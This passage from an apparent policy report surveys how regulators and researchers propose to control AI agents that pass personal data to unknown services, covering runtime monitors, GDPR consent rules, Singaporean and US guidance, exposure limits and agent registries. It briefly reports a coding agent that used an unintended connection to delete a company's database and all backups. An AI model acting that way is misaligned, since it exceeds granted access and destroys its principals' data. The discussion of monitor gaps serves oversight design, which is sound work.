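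In practice, the labels are the weak point. A program that fails to recognise a date of birth cannot stop an agent from sending it. Kahani and colleagues recommend blocking a call when the label is uncertain and the data are sensitive, which would cause more false alarms. Lawyers may also disagree with the rules. Kahani and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, which also ran the test agents, judge 251 of the violations from the text of the GDPR. Its judgments matched their scoring in 88% of cases overall but in only 71% of those about consent.

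None of the four rules covers who will receive the data, so C-Trace does not check the recipient's country, contract or owners. It also leaves out duties such as impact assessments and records of processing. A deployer could add a rule, in the same form as the consent rule, that allows a call to send personal data to a company only if an earlier event shows that the company accepted the necessary terms and those terms are still in force. The monitor could check this as quickly as it checks consent, but somebody would have to get the company to agree to the terms.

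The test agents also had fixed sets of tools. The policy lists no purpose for a newly found tool, so the minimisation rule bars it from receiving personal data unless the user's request names an approved purpose. For personal data, the monitor therefore treats an unknown tool much as an allowlist would.

Some violations become visible only over several steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes applying rules to the agent's whole path and showing the reviewer the relevant part of that path when the software pauses. It also warns that sending every action to a person would meet the letter of the AI Act's oversight article while defeating its purpose.

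### What governments advise

Official advice mostly favours combining controls, although governments differ in how far they have worked out the details. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* lists inventions the UK regulator would like to see, but does not require. It describes three layers of control: suppliers would build in basic protections, organisations would decide which information sources an agent may use and with what permissions, and individual users would control what the agent shares about them. The list also includes methods for testing whether an agent's actions comply with data protection law, and ways to put things right when something fails among several agents.

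IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, offers more practical detail. It recommends access controls that make forbidden tools impossible to call over instructions telling the model not to call them. It lists the same four triggers for human approval as the Spanish authority, and suggests asking for a written justification when the risk is high. The January version also advised whitelisting trusted servers and running code in a sandbox, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

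Two companies in the framework show how to layer controls. Dayos, a software company, lets its agent resolve 60% of internal IT requests by itself and audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The drug company MSD confines the agents in outside vendors' software to each vendor's own system by default, because their behavior across several systems may not have been tested. Dayos sorted tasks inside one company, which is easier than sorting unfamiliar counterparties, and MSD reduced its risk by preventing many outside dealings.

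IMDA advises deployers to cover security and data protection in their contracts with outside providers. If gaps remain, it advises them to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable, and perhaps to withhold sensitive data. A Singaporean company following this advice could decide to accept a gap, but an employer under the GDPR could not accept a missing processor contract.

Reid and colleagues deal most directly with unknown counterparties. They recommend a written policy on which counterparties an agent may engage, how much may be at stake, what it must verify first and when it must withdraw. Exposure limits cap the damage if the checks fail. They also suggest hard limits on an agent's rate of actions, total resource use and how often it calls a tool, though they concede that the right thresholds are hard to set.

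The total limit matters as much as the limit for each counterparty. If an agent can spend €5 with each new service and uses 300 of them, it can lose €1,500, and one attacker may own many of them. Exposure limits work better for money than for personal data, because a single call can disclose an entire CV.

In the United States, NIST has concentrated on common technical standards. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the initiative began in February 2026 and covers identity, security and the ability of different agents to work together. A separate NIST centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and NIST invited finance, health care and education organisations to describe their difficulties. Common identity standards would make it much easier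 for the procedure above to identify the operator reliably, but they would not bind an identified company to any terms.

The closest thing to that in these documents is the agreement Reid and colleagues describe for members of a federation. They suggest it could include cancellation periods for high-value commitments.

### Guidance or new duties?

Governments could adapt existing rules or impose new duties on agents. To adapt the rules, governments would explain how they apply when an agent chooses the counterparty, and publish standard accession terms, which a service could sign once to bind itself to every deployer in the scheme. Much of the legal basis already exists. The GDPR lets the European Commission issue standard terms for processors, the clauses for foreign transfers let new parties join, and the AI Act provides for voluntary model terms between providers and their suppliers. Guidance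 could settle whether an administrator may admit new members on everyone's behalf, and how far deployers may rely on a shared assessment.

The best argument for this route is that it gives strangers a binding agreement, the function they most often lack, without waiting for legislation. It could also keep up with the technology. MCP removed its opening handshake in July 2026, so a law requiring a check during the handshake would have needed amending within months. Speed matters because 80% of Fortune 500 companies were already running at least one agent in daily operations by late 2025, according to Donnelly.

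But accession terms bind only those who sign. The operator of a Swiss salary calculator may not know that agents use it and has little reason to sign. *AI Agents Under EU Law* points out that most operators of outside tools fall into none of the AI Act's regulated categories, so guidance on that Act could not oblige them to help.

New law could, for example by making organisations register their agents. Singapore announced in June 2026 that it would create a registry of AI agents for its 150,000 public officers. Fon (2026), in *AI agents must be as accountable as human workers*, argues that every organisation needs a record of which agents it has, who owns them, what they may do and what they have done. Her company, Ping Identity, sells identity software, but her examples are serious. In one, a coding agent found a connection that nobody had meant it to use and deleted a company's database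 and all the backups in nine seconds.

A public register with compulsory entry would most help people who never chose to deal with an agent, because anyone it injured could find its owner. It would help the Paris employer less. An internal registry like Singapore's covers an organisation's own agents, but the employer needs to know about someone else's service. Many such services, including the salary calculator, aren't agents, so a duty to register agents wouldn't cover them.

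The other option is a duty to control agents while they run. Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents' work across different systems. Such a duty falls on the deployer, which a regulator can identify and fine, and it works even if the counterparty never cooperates. A law could require a gateway that blocks sensitive data unless the recipient meets certain conditions, and inspectors could test it with sample calls. China's cyberspace regulator has already issued rules for agents, according to Hogan Lovells' *The month in 5 bytes* (2026).

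The technology is ready for narrow rules of this kind, such as blocking payments above a limit or calls to unlisted addresses, but not yet for broader ones. Nannini and colleagues consider it an unsolved engineering problem to define and monitor what an agent with many tools may do. Kahani and colleagues' monitor missed up to 12% of some kinds of violation when it lacked a tenth of its labels.

Article 25 of the GDPR already requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, so regulators could say in guidance, without a new statute, that they expect a gateway wherever an agent handling personal data can reach unknown services. A new statute would add more where no such duty exists, for example when an agent sends a company's trade secrets to a stranger or commits the company to a purchase. Only a new statute could place duties on tool operators who have signed no contract,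 although a European legislature would have trouble enforcing them against a small website in another part of the world.
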